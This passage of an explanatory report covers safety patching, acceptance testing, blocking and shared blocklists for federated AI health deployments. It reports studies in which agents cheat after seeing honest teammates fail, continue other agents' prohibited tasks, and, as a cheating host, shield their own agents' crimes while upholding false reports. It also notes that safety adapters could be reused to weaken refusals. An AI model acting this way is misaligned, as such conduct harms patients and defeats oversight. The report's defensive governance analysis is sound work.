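Publishing a patch also carries some risk. Han and Takahashi warn that people could reuse a safety adapter to weaken refusals, so they plan to review possible misuse before releasing theirs. Operators could still receive it privately, but the file would be hard to keep secret in a federation with many members.

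### An acceptance test for operators

The same patch can help one derivative and harm another, so each operator should test it on a copy of its own assistant, with the same instructions, filters and settings as the version patients use. The operator should decide what counts as a failure before seeing the results.

| Test | What to do | When to reject the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Original flaw | Repeat the requests that produced the bad answer | The bad answer appears more often than the agreed limit |
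| Nearby variants | Change the wording, units, language and order of the questions | The flaw returns in a form that patients might plausibly use |
| Harmless requests | Ask the old and new versions the same ordinary questions | The new version refuses noticeably more of them |
| Local tasks | Run the jobs that the assistant does every day | Accuracy falls below the agreed limit |
| Rollback | Remove the patch and repeat several earlier requests | The previous behavior does not come back |

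An operator can use the same arithmetic as for reproducing a bad answer to decide whether a patch fixes the original flaw well enough to accept. If *n* independent tries on the patched system produce no bad answer, the operator can be 95% confident that the true rate of bad answers is below about 3/*n*. That bound is about 1% after 300 clean tries and about 0.1% after 3,000.

Those figures apply only to the kinds of questions tested. A patch might correct the answer to a user who writes "I weigh 150 pounds" but fail when a parent gives a child's weight in stones and pounds, or mentions it several messages before asking about medicine. Test variants should include such cases. The patch maker should not see all of them in advance, or the patch may work only on the examples used to build it.

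The test of harmless requests should include questions that sound alarming, such as how many painkillers are too many or what to do if a child swallows bleach. Refusing to answer these could be as dangerous as answering some harmful requests. Staff should also read a sample of the answers, because Han and Takahashi found cases where the judges changed their verdict from "answered" to "refused" even though the opening of the answer was almost identical.

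Operators need to test local tasks separately because public benchmarks may not cover them. If the assistant books appointments in two languages, the operator should check bookings in both. The operator should not deploy a patch that makes the assistant send patients to the wrong clinic, even if it passes every other test.

Operators should have a way to roll back a patch before any patient uses the patched version. A separate adapter is easy to unload, but operators that merge adapters into the weights to simplify running the model need a complete copy of the earlier version, along with its instructions and filter settings. If a patch fails the test, the operator should remove it and keep the feature switched off or behind a temporary filter until a better patch arrives. An operator that later fine-tunes the assistant again should repeat the whole test, since the new training could bring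 the flaw back.

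## Getting fixes installed where staff are few

Most of the 40 health services have no engineer to run an acceptance test, so even a good patch could go uninstalled for months. The closest evidence on that delay comes from volunteers who run fediverse servers and from scans of self-hosted AI servers.

### How quickly fediverse administrators act

*Will Admins Cope?* (Anaobi, Raman and colleagues, 2023) tracks 1,740 instances of Pleroma, a lightweight fediverse program similar to Mastodon, from December 2020 to October 2021. The data cover 133,800 users and 29.9 million posts. Every four hours, the researchers recorded who administered each instance and which *policies* it had, the rules its software applies to posts or whole servers.

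Most instances (71.6%) had only one administrator. Over the ten months, posts grew by 60.3% and the number of administrators by 35.6%. Only 6.9% of instances gained an administrator, and many of those that gained the most administrators had fewer than 1,000 users. Administrators can delegate moderation, but of the 819 instances that published this information, only 3.5% had a moderator who wasn't also the administrator.

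Two thirds of the instances (66.9%) ran only the default policies. Their administrators may not have known about the others, may have lacked the time or skill to use them, or may not have wanted them. Administrators have to set up SimplePolicy, the main tool for acting against a particular server, by hand. Only 28.8% of instances had done so, and that share hardly changed. But these instances covered 85.4% of users, so larger instances were evidently more likely to use it.

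Instances took an average of 82.3 days after first contact with another server to adopt their first policy against it. They responded faster to well-known offenders, averaging 19 days for Gab compared with 98.4 for neckbeard.xyz, a controversial but more obscure instance.

Anaobi and colleagues call this lag a "rudimentary proxy" for how long an administrator takes to identify a problem. They measure it from when the two servers first connect, but the other server may have behaved well for the first two months. An administrator may also have noticed the problem within a day and decided to wait. The researchers left out the 55% of connections that began before they started collecting data, because they couldn't date them. The average also includes only cases in which an administrator eventually acted, and no lag could be longer than the ten months of data. The true reaction time could therefore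 be shorter or longer than 82.3 days, and blocking a server is a different task from installing a patch.

Dedicated moderators seem to have made instances more likely to act, but not much faster. Among instances without dedicated moderators, 70% had taken no action through SimplePolicy, compared with 38% of those with them. Some of that gap may exist because administrators who care more about moderation are also more likely to recruit moderators. Instances with dedicated moderators took 103 days on average to act, compared with 111 for the rest.

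### Missing tools and missing money

Roth and Lai (2024), in *Securing Federated Platforms*, compared the moderation tools of centralized and federated social networks and interviewed 32 developers, moderators and others who work on federated ones. On most measures, the federated networks' tools were weaker and scaled less well. The main obstacles were underdeveloped technology and the lack of lasting funding for safety work.

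In a later article, *Online Safety and the “Great Decentralization”*, Lai and Roth (2024) report that most of the large federated platforms could not automatically match uploads against known child sexual abuse images or restrict links to spam and phishing sites. Moderators often had to go through material post by post, and large spam or harassment campaigns easily overwhelmed them. Lai and Roth consider funding the most urgent gap, because volunteers build and maintain the tools at their own expense or on short-term grants.

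Independent Federated Trust and Safety (IFTAS), a nonprofit that supports fediverse moderators, surveys them every year. Its *2025 Social Web Trust & Safety Needs Assessment Report* (2026) covers 184 services with about seven million accounts and 290 moderators. There was roughly one moderator for every 3,500 active accounts, compared with one for every 1,200 a year earlier, though a different mix of services may explain some of the change. Only 16.8% of services had moderation around the clock, and one in five moderators reported trauma or burnout. The services that disclosed their finances together raised $13,933 a month and had fixed costs of $21,402. According to IFTAS's *The 2026 Social Web Operations Survey is Open* (2026), 45% of administrators in the 2025 survey did three or more major jobs at once, such as systems engineer, policy writer and moderator.

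IFTAS has been short of money, like the people it helps. It grew out of conversations in November 2022, when millions of people were looking for alternatives to Twitter (IFTAS, *Fediverse Trust and Safety*, 2024). It raised more than $400,000 in 18 months. But IFTAS's *Funding Challenges and the Future of Our Work*, from early 2025, reports that a year of appeals to companies, foundations and the public had brought in just under $10,000. IFTAS's director, Jaz-Michael King, had never drawn a salary.

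IFTAS's most expensive project checked images from participating servers against records of known child sexual abuse material and handled the legal reporting. Moderators had consistently told IFTAS that they needed this most. The technology alone cost over $60,000 a year, and a budget that included the service came to $1.2 million. IFTAS closed it in 2025, along with FediCheck, which had let administrators subscribe to outside blocklists and apply them automatically.

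After the closures, IFTAS's *Staying the Course* said that the remaining work had funding for at least a year. By January 2026, IFTAS described itself as critically underfunded, with one full-time, unpaid staff member. In July, IFTAS (2026) announced that it was ending its web service for tracking which servers others block, and told users to stop relying on it immediately because it was broken. Downloadable lists have replaced the service. The organization is still active, and on November 30 IFTAS (2026) published comments on a proposed EU law on children's safety online.

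### Outdated AI servers

People who host their own AI also fall behind on updates. Ollama is a program for downloading and running open-weight models. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet every day from February 2025 to February 2026 for Ollama servers that anyone could connect to. The number of open servers grew, and old versions remained visible throughout the year.

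LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) counted 12,269 open servers in February 2026. About 1,000 of them (8%) ran versions with a flaw from 2024 that can give an attacker full control of the machine. Malware Patrol's undated report, *Thousands of Ollama Servers Publicly Accessible*, found that only about 7% of 4,400 sampled servers ran the latest stable release.

These figures concern software security, not model behavior. A server could run the newest Ollama with a model that still has the dosing flaw, or an old Ollama with a corrected model. The version counts also exclude the agent programs that people connect to Ollama.

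The samples are probably worse than average, since a careful operator would not leave a server open to strangers. The scans also disagree on how many such servers exist. SC Media's *Internet-exposed Ollama AI servers widespread* reports that the security companies SentinelOne and Censys together counted 175,000. Of those, 48% let a model call tools, which can mean running code or retrieving live data, so a neglected server may be able to do more harm than giving a bad answer.

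### An illustration with 1,000 nodes

Suppose 1,000 nodes share a flaw and a working patch comes out today. Each day that one node goes without the patch is one *node-day* of exposure. If every node takes 82.3 days to install it, the total is 82,300 node-days.

Now suppose that 669 of the nodes, matching the share of Pleroma instances on default policies, receive the patch automatically within seven days. The other 331 still take 82.3 days:

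669 × 7 + 331 × 82.3 = 4,683 + 27,241 ≈ 31,900

Exposure falls by 61%, and the slower third of nodes accounts for 85% of the remaining exposure. Further improving the automatic updates would therefore reduce exposure much less than helping the slow nodes.

| Scenario | Node-days of exposure |
|---|---|
| All 1,000 nodes take 82.3 days | 82,300 |
| 669 take 7 days and 331 take 82.3 | 31,900 |
| 669 take 1 day and 331 take 82.3 | 27,900 |
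| 669 take 7 days and 331 take half as long as before | 18,300 |

Only the 82.3 days and the 66.9% come from data, and neither figure is about AI patches. The seven days are invented. The calculation assumes that AI operators would install patches as slowly as Pleroma administrators imposed policies, and that operators who leave their settings alone would also leave automatic updates on. It also assumes that every node has the flaw, that the patch works on all of them, and that every node matters equally.

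That last assumption could be badly wrong. If the 331 slow nodes served 85.4% of all patients, the same share of users as the Pleroma instances that used SimplePolicy, the average patient would face the flaw for about 71 days, even with automatic updates elsewhere. But operators who change their settings probably pay more attention, so they might install a patch much sooner than the calculation assumes.

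### Safe defaults and automatic updates

A safe default helps operators who never open the settings. In March 2021, Pleroma's developers released a version that switched on two more policies in every new or upgraded installation. One lets administrators tag users' posts as sensitive, and the other flags posts with certain hashtags. Anaobi and colleagues found the first on 54.6% of instances and the second on 34.3%, both above the 28.8% for SimplePolicy. But a new default takes effect on an existing server only after somebody upgrades it, which may be why most instances lacked the hashtag policy.

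An AI developer could similarly ship a model with a safety filter turned on by default. An operator without an engineer would then have the filter unless someone deliberately removed it. The default would still need updating when a new flaw turned up.

Automatic updates mean no one has to remember to install fixes. Some fediverse programs already handle blocklists this way. GoToSocial can subscribe to a list and import changes automatically, and IFTAS says a growing number of platforms build in its lists or offer them as defaults. Shared lists can achieve wide coverage. After the FBI seized the domain of a Mastodon server in November 2026, IFTAS's *Statement on Recent FBI Domain Seizure of a Social Web Domain* (2026) reported that 92.6% of the services it monitors were blocking that domain. But this was one notorious server, and the figure does not show how long the blocking took or how much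 of it was automatic.

Both remedies give power to whoever writes the defaults or sends the updates. On Pleroma, that person or group would decide for two thirds of the instances. IFTAS itself warns that overwhelmed small communities adopt blocklists they cannot vet. For AI, honest mistakes are also a danger, because an automatic system could install a harmful patch on 669 nodes within a week.

Testing each update on a few volunteers' nodes first would catch some of these mistakes while adding fairly little exposure. In the illustration, holding back the other automatic updates for an extra week would add at most 4,683 node-days, about a sixth of the exposure from the slow third. A supplier could also limit automatic installation to filters and other changes that are easy to undo, and leave new weights for each operator to approve.

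Operators may insist on approving updates and being able to reverse them. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Attitudes, Imagined Roles, and Governance Boundaries for AI in Decentralized Social Media*, interviewed 20 people who run or moderate federated servers. The interviewees wanted help from AI but would not let it act on its own authority, and they insisted on being able to reverse what it did. They were talking about moderation tools, but operators at a health service would probably react the same way if an update changed their assistant without their approval.

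### A shared on-call service

Even with updates, a small operator needs someone to decide whether a strange answer is an emergency and to repair an assistant that stops working after a patch. Several operators could share that person.

Keeping one engineer on duty at all times means covering 168 hours a week. That takes just over four people working 40 hours each, or at least five allowing for holidays and illness. No small health service could justify that many posts alone, but if 40 services shared them, each would fund about an eighth of a post.

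IFTAS's image-checking service is the nearest precedent, and its problem was money. More than 50 servers signed up during its gradual launch, according to *Last Week in Fediverse*. Split among 50 servers, the technology would have cost each about $1,200 a year, before any legal advice or human review. That is a lot for volunteers who can't cover their existing costs. Health services have budgets and legal duties to their patients, so they might be able to fund a shared service, but 40 finance departments would have to agree to pay for it.

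Hosting companies could do part of the work. Xu and colleagues found that open Ollama servers were heavily concentrated in the networks of cloud and hosting companies, and they note that action by those providers could reach many of these servers. A company that rents out the machines could at least warn customers whose software is years old, even if it cannot change their models.

An on-call team needs access to the systems it repairs, which makes the team powerful and an attractive target for attackers. Some fediverse moderators distrust even limited arrangements. One respondent to IFTAS's survey called its image scanning "a data grab", and another accused IFTAS of building mechanisms for government and corporate control. IFTAS replied that everything it offers is optional. Servers also risk relying on a service that later closes, as happened to those that used IFTAS's image checking.

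Commercial suppliers may last longer, but they bring a different dependence. The program for FediDay's *Safety as Public Infrastructure?* (2026), a panel at a September conference, notes that the network around the social media company Bluesky still relies on that company's systems for critical moderation. IFTAS uses the term "commercial capture" for a future in which small teams can cope only by adopting a few corporate services. This has happened to some extent with email. Lai and Roth cite the argument that the cost of fighting spam helped Google and Microsoft become dominant.

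Lai and Roth nevertheless support some shared infrastructure, because refusing it can centralize a network too. If small servers fill up with spam and abuse, their users will leave for companies that can afford moderators, such as Meta, which has more than 15,000. Similarly, a health service that cannot keep its own assistant safe will probably rent one from a large vendor, and it will then give up more control than it would have given up to a shared engineer.

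### Tools that direct attention

Software can also help a small staff decide where to look. Researchers have built several such tools for the fediverse and usually report an F1 score for them. The score combines the share of a tool's warnings that are correct with the share of real cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

WatchGen, by Anaobi and colleagues, gives an administrator a list of servers that may need action. It learns from features such as the number of posts and the frequency of hate words. With data pooled from all the servers, it reached an F1 of 0.77. Its warnings were correct 88% of the time, but it missed about a third of the servers that administrators acted against. When each server could learn only from those it was connected to, the average F1 fell to 0.55.

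Small instances did worst in that second test. Only 4.4% of instances scoring below 0.6 had more than 50,000 posts, compared with 65.4% of those scoring higher. WatchGen is therefore least useful to administrators of small instances, who most need help, unless someone runs a central pool of data. That person would have considerable influence over which servers come under suspicion.

FedMod tries to avoid a central pool by using federated learning, so servers share model parameters but not their labeled posts. *Collaborative Content Moderation in the Fediverse* (Zia, Raman and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 219,577 posts from 50 Mastodon servers. Each server trained on 128 labeled posts, then combined its model with those of two servers that had similar trending hashtags. The average score rose from 0.63 to 0.71 for detecting harmful posts and from 0.69 to 0.73 for detecting bots.

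Sharing works only if the servers roughly agree on what is harmful. Zia and colleagues gave some servers the opposite definition of harm. When a quarter of the servers had the reversed definition, the others still did better than they would have alone, but when half had it, the others did worse. Few real communities disagree that completely, though a malicious server could pretend to. The labels for harmful posts came from Perspective, Google's automated scoring service, not administrators. Zia and colleagues advise against moderating with Perspective directly, partly because servers would then depend on a company that might start charging.

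DeTox-Fed looks for toxic conversations, taking into account who takes part, how the mood changes and how the replies are structured. Leonidou, Salamanos and colleagues (2026) report that it scored up to about 0.70 on Pleroma and 0.75 on Mastodon. Prompting OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 20 examples did better, at about 0.74 and 0.80. But test runs with the language models cost roughly $5 to $53, and a server would have to pay for each new conversation. Training and running DeTox-Fed on the Mastodon data took about three minutes and cost an estimated 32 cents.

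Here too, a larger server typically has a special role, as the coordinator that combines everyone's updates. Small servers may have too little data to take part. On Pleroma, 485 instances had enough data when each needed 20 labeled conversations for training, but only 181 did when each needed 500. The labels in the main tests came from another automated model, so the scores don't measure agreement with real moderators.

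None of these tools repairs anything, and their scores come from past data, not from use by working administrators. Several of the operators Zhang and colleagues interviewed wanted warnings and risk scores for other servers. Some also feared that combining AI judgments would concentrate influence again, and one wanted to see the settings behind another server's ratings so they could contest them.

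For AI patches, the equivalent would be a list of nodes that have probably not installed the fix, starting with those that serve the most people. No one seems to have built one. If an on-call team in the illustration used such a list to help ten of the 331 slow operators each working day, it would reach the last one in under seven weeks, and the average wait would be about 23 days. Exposure among those nodes would fall from 27,241 node-days to under 8,000. The team would need to know which operators were slow, and each operator would have to give it access.

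## Cutting off a deployment that stays unsafe

Suppose one of the 40 health services is still running the flawed assistant six weeks after the other 39 installed the fix. The others can only decide how much their own systems should still exchange with it. Social media administrators have long faced this decision.

### From a private message to a full block

According to the *Fediverse Governance Findings Report*, which draws on interviews with people who run Mastodon and similar servers, the only built-in way for fediverse administrators to put pressure on another server's team is to threaten to limit or block that server. Some teams send a private message first. One moderator who gets many reports about another server's users first asks its administrator whether something is going on and whether they can deal with it. If they can't, the moderator may limit the server. Teams tend to skip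 these steps for servers that exist to send spam or abuse.

Software offers several settings between sending a message and blocking a server. GoToSocial's *Domain Limits* lists five that an administrator can adjust separately: content warnings, media, follows, posts and accounts. An administrator can, for example, mute everyone on a server except the people local users already follow. On Mastodon, when an administrator limits a server, local users also have to approve new follows from it.

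| Step | In the fediverse | Among AI deployments | When to step back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private contact | Message the other administrator | Call the operator and send a test that shows the flaw | The operator repairs the flaw or turns the feature off |
| Warning | Announce a coming limit or block | Send written notice with a deadline and the next step | The operator meets the deadline |
| Filtering | Refuse images or add content warnings | Screen the node's messages or accept only fixed-format data | Repeated tests find nothing to filter |
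| Limited connection | Hide accounts from people who don't follow them | Slow the agent's requests, withdraw tools or narrow its tasks | The node passes the tests and a trial period |
| Full block | Suspend the server | Revoke the agents' credentials or remove the model from a hub | An outside tester confirms the repair, and the node returns on a limited connection |

The last column is a suggestion. Many fediverse teams publish a list of the servers they block, but most publish no rules for when they block or reconnect. IFTAS has been promoting a template that teams can use to write down their own rules and commit to following them.

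For AI agents, a full block could mean revoking credentials. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a federation of eight organizations that each issue signed certificates to their own agents. Other members accept a request only if one of the eight signed the certificate and nobody has revoked the agent's identity. The paper's simulation tests only the revocation of a whole partner organization, the closest AI counterpart to defederation.

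A cutoff can also cover only part of an agent's authority. *VERA* (2026) proposes revoking a single delegation (one party's grant of authority to another), so that an agent with authority from another source can keep working. The unpatched service's agent might then lose the right to send medication lists to other services but still book appointments with them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) suggests narrowing an agent's scope where ending its authority entirely would cause significant loss. The parties would agree on remedies and notice periods in advance. Revoking the agent's authority would also invalidate the credentials it had passed to its sub-agents.

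A revocation works only if other systems check for it. Reid and colleagues give the example of a company that lowers its purchasing agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. Similarly, a service that checked a partner's credentials last month may keep accepting messages from an agent that everyone else has cut off. An agent can also return under a new identity unless the federation ties identities to known operators.

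Removing a model from a hub disconnects nobody, but a hosting company can stop a flawed assistant altogether.

### What happened after 214 blocks

*The Effects of Group Sanctions on Participation and Toxicity* (Colglazier, TeBlunthuis and Shaw, 2024) provides the best evidence on the effects of blocking. It studies 214 defederation events on Mastodon and Pleroma in 2021 and 2022. The final sample had 258 accounts on 71 blocked servers and 150 accounts on 52 blocking servers. Each account had replied to someone on the other server in the 13 weeks before the block, so each lost a connection it had used.

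People post less for many reasons, so a fall after a block does not show that the block caused it. Colglazier and colleagues therefore paired each account with a similar one that had not gone through a block. They matched accounts on how much they posted, how often they replied to people on other servers, how many servers those people were on, and how many active accounts their own server had. Then they made a *difference-in-differences* estimate, which subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the affected group:

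effect = (affected after − affected before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

The median affected account on a blocked server posted 18.5 times in the week before a block and 13 times in the week after. The median comparison account posted 20.5 times in both weeks, so the affected median fell by 5.5 posts a week relative to the comparison median.

The subtraction is valid only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the block. Nobody can observe that directly, though the groups did follow similar trends beforehand. If an administrator announced a block in advance, people could also have changed their behavior before the "after" period began.

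For their main result, Colglazier and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all the weeks. Modeled activity on the blocked servers fell 21%, from 24.9 to 19.6 posts a week, while the matched accounts ended at 22.8. The model's coefficients imply that this 21% drop is in addition to the general decline, with a plausible range of 11% to 31%.

Activity on the blocking servers did not change detectably. But the model's range for those servers runs from a 22% fall to a 7% rise, so a loss as large as the one on the blocked side is still possible. The raw counts make a large loss less likely. The median account on a blocking server posted 54.5 fewer times in the 13 weeks after a block than in the 13 weeks before, and the median comparison account posted 53.5 fewer times.

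Colglazier and colleagues also scored each post's toxicity with Perspective and found no detectable change on either side. This is only weak evidence that blocking fails to improve behavior, because Mastodon does not tell users why another server has blocked theirs, and users who had replied across the connection had not necessarily caused the trouble.

The sample is also unusual because it leaves out the many blocks between servers whose users have no known history of contact and so would have little to lose. Some people on blocked servers may have opened an account elsewhere, which would appear in these data as a drop in posting.

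The most important omission for judging whether blocks lead to repairs is the 1,347 blocks that did not stay on the public record for 92 days. Administrators may have lifted some of them because the other server had improved.

### A year of blocking on Mastodon

*On the Effects of Decentralized Moderation on Network Robustness and Information Diffusion* (Arregui-García, La Cava and colleagues, 2026) covers blocking across a much larger part of the network. It combines daily blocklists from August 2023 to July 2024 with a snapshot of who followed whom, and 5,413 instances had both kinds of data. About 932 instances issued blocks and 4,848 received them, so several hundred must have done both. The lists contained about 45,000 blocks on an average day.

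From one day to the next, 98.6% of pairs of instances stayed in the same state, but this figure does not show how long a typical block lasts. Most pairs either had no connection or followed each other throughout. Arregui-García and colleagues also treated the follows in their snapshot as fixed for the year, which produces some of the stability. Small daily changes can also add up. If 1.4% of pairs changed each day, independently and without changing back, about a third would be different after a month. The data also do not show whether blocked instances improved.

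Arregui-García and colleagues then simulated how information might spread. They put every instance that issued blocks in one group and those that were mainly blocked in another. Information passed easily within a group, but crossed to an instance in the other group only if a large enough share of that instance's neighbors already had it. In the most favorable setting, information reached about 96% of the blocking group when it started there, and about 80% of the blocked group when it started there. Information also traveled more reliably from the blocking group to the blocked group than in the other direction.

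When the researchers turned every block into an open connection, information spread further. They conclude that blocking effectively isolates servers that break common norms. But they did not trace real posts, and they assumed that information would need more support to cross between groups. Treating each lifted block as an active connection probably also exaggerates the effect, because many blocks separate servers with no known contact.

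### What a block can stop

A block works best against spread from agent to agent, one of the four ways an unsafe behavior can reach other deployments. In Vaid's networks, agents with a cheating neighbor were far more likely to cheat, so removing that neighbor should help, but Vaid did not test this by cutting connections partway through. Seeing honest teammates fail can also lead agents to cheat. Among agents that saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14% cheated, compared with none of those that saw an empty record.

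How much a block helps depends on how fast it comes. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, estimate the number of new cases that one affected agent causes as

*R* = (*λ*/*γ*) × *q*

where *λ* is how many agents it passes its work to per hour, *q* is the chance that each recipient continues the unsafe behavior, and *γ* is the rate at which affected agents recover or get cut off. An affected agent stays active for 1/*γ* hours on average. Suppose it contacts two others an hour and 40% of them give in. If the operators take five hours to cut it off, it causes four new cases. If they take one hour, it causes 0.8, and the outbreak dies out.

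Those figures are invented, but Wu and colleagues did test how often agents continue unsafe work. Across four set-ups, agents took a prohibited action in 0% to 5% of normal tasks, but in 40% to 95% of cases when they were given another agent's unfinished unsafe task and told to continue it. The experiment covers a single handover, so it does not show an outbreak or test whether cutting connections would end one. Wu and colleagues also note that their model counts a quarantined agent as contained even if nobody has corrected it.

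A block has to cover every connection, including those nobody set up on purpose. Wu and colleagues ran two supposedly separate agent environments on one machine and passed data between them over a default network. Turning off the receiving environment's network stopped the transfer. Similarly, two health services could refuse each other's messages while their agents keep reading a shared folder.

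*G-Safeguard* (2025) and *BlindGuard* (2025) describe software to detect agents that appear to be under attack and cut their links to others automatically. *BlindGuard* reports lower attack success, but in one case it wrongly flagged a harmless central agent and stopped it from passing anything on. In a federation where one node distributes patches, cutting off that node by mistake could delay the fix for everyone.

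### What a block leaves unrepaired

A block does not protect the unpatched health service's own patients, and it cannot remove an inherited flaw from anyone else's assistant. It protects nobody if the service's agents never send dosing advice to the other 39.

Blocking may also make a repair less likely. If the services use one connection for both clinical messages and maintenance, cutting it blocks warnings, test results and new patches. The isolated service probably has the fewest staff and so needs the most help. Separate connections would let the other services refuse its clinical messages but still send it fixes and answer its staff's questions. This remedy is an inference, and no one seems to have tried it in a federation of AI deployments.

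Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Cities* (2025), based on a workshop with 18 experts, notes that blocking a server also cuts off users who may not even know about the misconduct. Administrators sometimes block servers that were the targets of a spam attack, not its source, and those servers may be unable to reconnect after the attack ends. Mastodon users sanctioned by moderators get an email by default and can appeal within 20 days, but most servers have no such process for servers they block.

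The Carnegie Endowment recommends that large commercial servers use blocks sparingly and put more effort into moderating what comes from small ones. Meta, which runs the largest such service, Threads, supported the work, but the reasoning also applies to health services. A big hospital group has the resources to filter a small clinic's messages, while the clinic, if blocked, may not be able to manage without the hospital's referrals.

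But there is also a good argument for cutting off a deployment before it harms anyone. One team interviewed for the *Fediverse Governance Findings Report* described asking its members whether to connect to Threads. The members were evenly divided, but the most vulnerable wanted a block, and the team decided it would be wrong to wait until they had been harmed. Similarly, a service whose agents receive medication lists from an unpatched node should stop accepting them until the node is patched.

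Someone also has to decide which node is at fault. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) simulated a town in which AI agents from three organizations could commit crimes and report one another. When the organization that ran the central host cheated, it let through 71 crimes by its own agents, upheld none of the 42 complaints against them and upheld all 55 of its own false reports against innocent agents. When every organization checked a shared record for itself, the same cheating produced no crimes or false convictions in ten runs. Two of the researchers designed the protocol behind that record, but the team registered its plans in advance and published its code and data. If one of the 40 services ran the shared platform, the others would have good reason to want their own evidence before accepting a block.

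### Whether the threat of a block leads to repairs

Supporters of blocking can reply that the main benefit comes before anyone is blocked. An operator who expects to lose its connections has a reason to install the patch, and a federation that never blocks anyone cannot make that threat. In simple terms, the threat should work when

*p* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the others carry it out, *L* is what the operator would lose and *c* is the cost of the repair. A service that depends on the others for referrals has a lot to lose. One that runs a downloaded model and exchanges nothing with anyone has nothing to lose. And if a service has no one who can install the patch, a threat may only persuade it to hide the problem. Offering that service an engineer would lower *c*, which may work better than raising *L*.

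Nobody appears to have measured how often such threats lead to repairs. In the interviews, administrators described contacting each other before acting, and some would reconsider. One administrator who blocked Threads over Meta's record on moderation said Meta could still earn the team's trust but had not yet. After other servers isolated it, Gab left the fediverse instead of changing its policies. But Gab never wanted to follow the other servers' rules, so its case is weak evidence of how a clinic that has fallen behind on updates would respond.

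The closest experiment in AI punished agents, not their operators. In earlier simulations with a single honest host, Hyland-Wood and colleagues let agents report crimes and have the offenders sanctioned. In one study, one agent committed 86% to 100% of the crimes in each run and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. Sanctioned agents committed their next crime after a median of one hour of game time. When the system instead blocked harmful actions before they took effect, it stopped 341 attempts, and no crimes occurred in 18 runs.

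All the agents ran versions of one model, Grok, and the main offender's instructions encouraged its behavior, so other agents might respond differently. Still, there is no obvious reason to expect losing privileges to change an agent's behavior unless that information reaches the agent and affects what it does next. The operator can change the agent's instructions, install a patch or switch it off, so a threat should go to the operator.

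*Deliberative Curation* (2026), a design for knowledge bases that AI agents maintain together, uses escalating penalties meant to deter operators who pay attention. For those who don't, measures such as slowing an agent's requests limit the damage. An operator can also quarantine its own broken agent, but only for a fixed time. If it has not repaired the agent by then, the usual penalties begin. This gives operators a reason to admit a problem early, though nobody has tested the design in a real federation.

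The steps can only deter operators who know what will trigger them. Reid and colleagues, by contrast, recommend hiding the triggers for automatic slowdowns and pauses in shared environments so that agents cannot game them. Secrecy makes sense for their concern, which is agents that together use up a shared resource. It would be self-defeating for a missing patch, because the other services want the operator to avoid the trigger by installing the patch.

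The other 39 services should immediately stop accepting dosing information from the agents of the service that has ignored six weeks of calls. They don't need anyone's agreement to do this. They should also set a date for cutting its other connections and offer it an engineer before then. These steps don't protect its patients in the meantime. To do that, the others would have to persuade someone with power over the service's assistant, such as its hosting company or the health ministry that funds the service, to stop it from answering dosing questions.

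## Sharing lists of unsafe deployments and models

The other 39 services know the assistant is unpatched because they spent six weeks calling its operator. A pharmacy chain whose agents have just started exchanging messages with the assistant doesn't know this. Fediverse administrators use shared blocklists to deal with this problem, and people now keep similar lists for AI models and agents. Importing a list saves an operator a lot of investigation, but any mistakes the maintainer made come with it.

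### How maintainers build a list

Moderators interviewed for *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) said they hear about bad servers from user reports, other people's lists and #FediBlock, a hashtag for public warnings. They look into each server, block it if necessary and sometimes publish the block. The maintainer of a shared list collects many of these decisions and publishes a selection as a file that other administrators can download, review and import.

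Maintainers choose entries in three main ways. For a *manual* list, a person or team judges each server, as IFTAS does for its Do Not Interact list. For a *consensus* list, the maintainer counts how many other administrators already block the server. Garden Fence, for example, includes a server only if at least six of its seven source lists do, according to The Nexus of Privacy's *Blocklists in the ActivityPub fediverse* (2023). A *severity-based* list includes only the servers with the worst behavior.

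Many maintainers combine these methods. Seirdy (2023), in *My Fediverse blocklists*, starts with the blocks on a server that Seirdy moderates. A server from that list normally goes onto a second list, Tier-0, if at least 15 of 27 other blocklists also include it. Tier-0 has more than 350 entries. Seirdy then puts roughly the worse half on a third list, FediNuke, based on both how bad each server is and how likely it is to harm people elsewhere. FediNuke may therefore omit a terrible server that has little contact with other servers.

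IFTAS's consensus list, CARIAD, draws on large Mastodon services whose blocks affect about half of all Mastodon accounts. IFTAS reviews each new entry, and since July 2026 it has offered separate versions for 51%, 66% and 80% agreement. Meta's Threads was on the list because so many services block it, and IFTAS told administrators who wanted to connect to Threads to make an exception before importing the list. Many administrators block the servers on a consensus list, but some may object to a server's owner rather than to anything dangerous on it.

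### What moderators think of the lists

Zhang, Hwang and colleagues found that only 364 (20%) of 1,807 Mastodon servers with at least ten active users published their blocks, and only 169 of those gave reasons. Among the largest servers, 45% published their blocks, compared with 14% of the smallest, so a consensus list compiled from public data will draw disproportionately on large servers' blocks.

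The researchers also compared five shared lists: Tier-0, FediNuke, Garden Fence, CARIAD and Do Not Interact. All five relied on decisions made at other servers, which the maintainers often did not name. Seirdy withholds the names so that people blame Seirdy for a bad entry and not the administrators whose lists were used as sources. Tier-0 and Garden Fence had fairly detailed documentation, while IFTAS did not disclose how it chose entries for Do Not Interact.

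The study also covered four tools. FediCheck, which IFTAS has since closed, and FediBlockHole applied lists automatically. Fediseer and The Bad Space work more like directories, where an administrator can look up what others think of a server. Some of the tools sorted entries by type of harm, which makes it easier to import entries about spam servers, for example, without those about disputes over etiquette.

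Zhang, Hwang and colleagues then interviewed 11 moderators and one experienced writer on the fediverse. The interviewees disagreed about how much damage it does to block a server that doesn't deserve it. The writer thought a mistaken block was "not the end of the world", because people could complain and get it lifted, whereas missing a harmful server could expose users to harassment. One moderator refused to apply "someone else's moral judgment" to a whole community. Another worried that hostile groups would mass-report marginalized communities to get them blocked.

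Moderators' choices depended as much on time as on principle. A moderator of a small server used automatic updates because the team had no time to check servers. Another preferred to review every block by hand, but would consider using a list if neo-Nazi servers appeared faster than one person could deal with them. Several people wanted better *receipts*, the fediverse's word for the evidence behind a block. They wanted to see who had made a decision and when, and whether the block had been copied from another list. Twelve interviews are too few to show how common these views are, but the need for receipts fits the finding that fewer than half of the public lists included reasons.

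### Judging a server and cutting off its users

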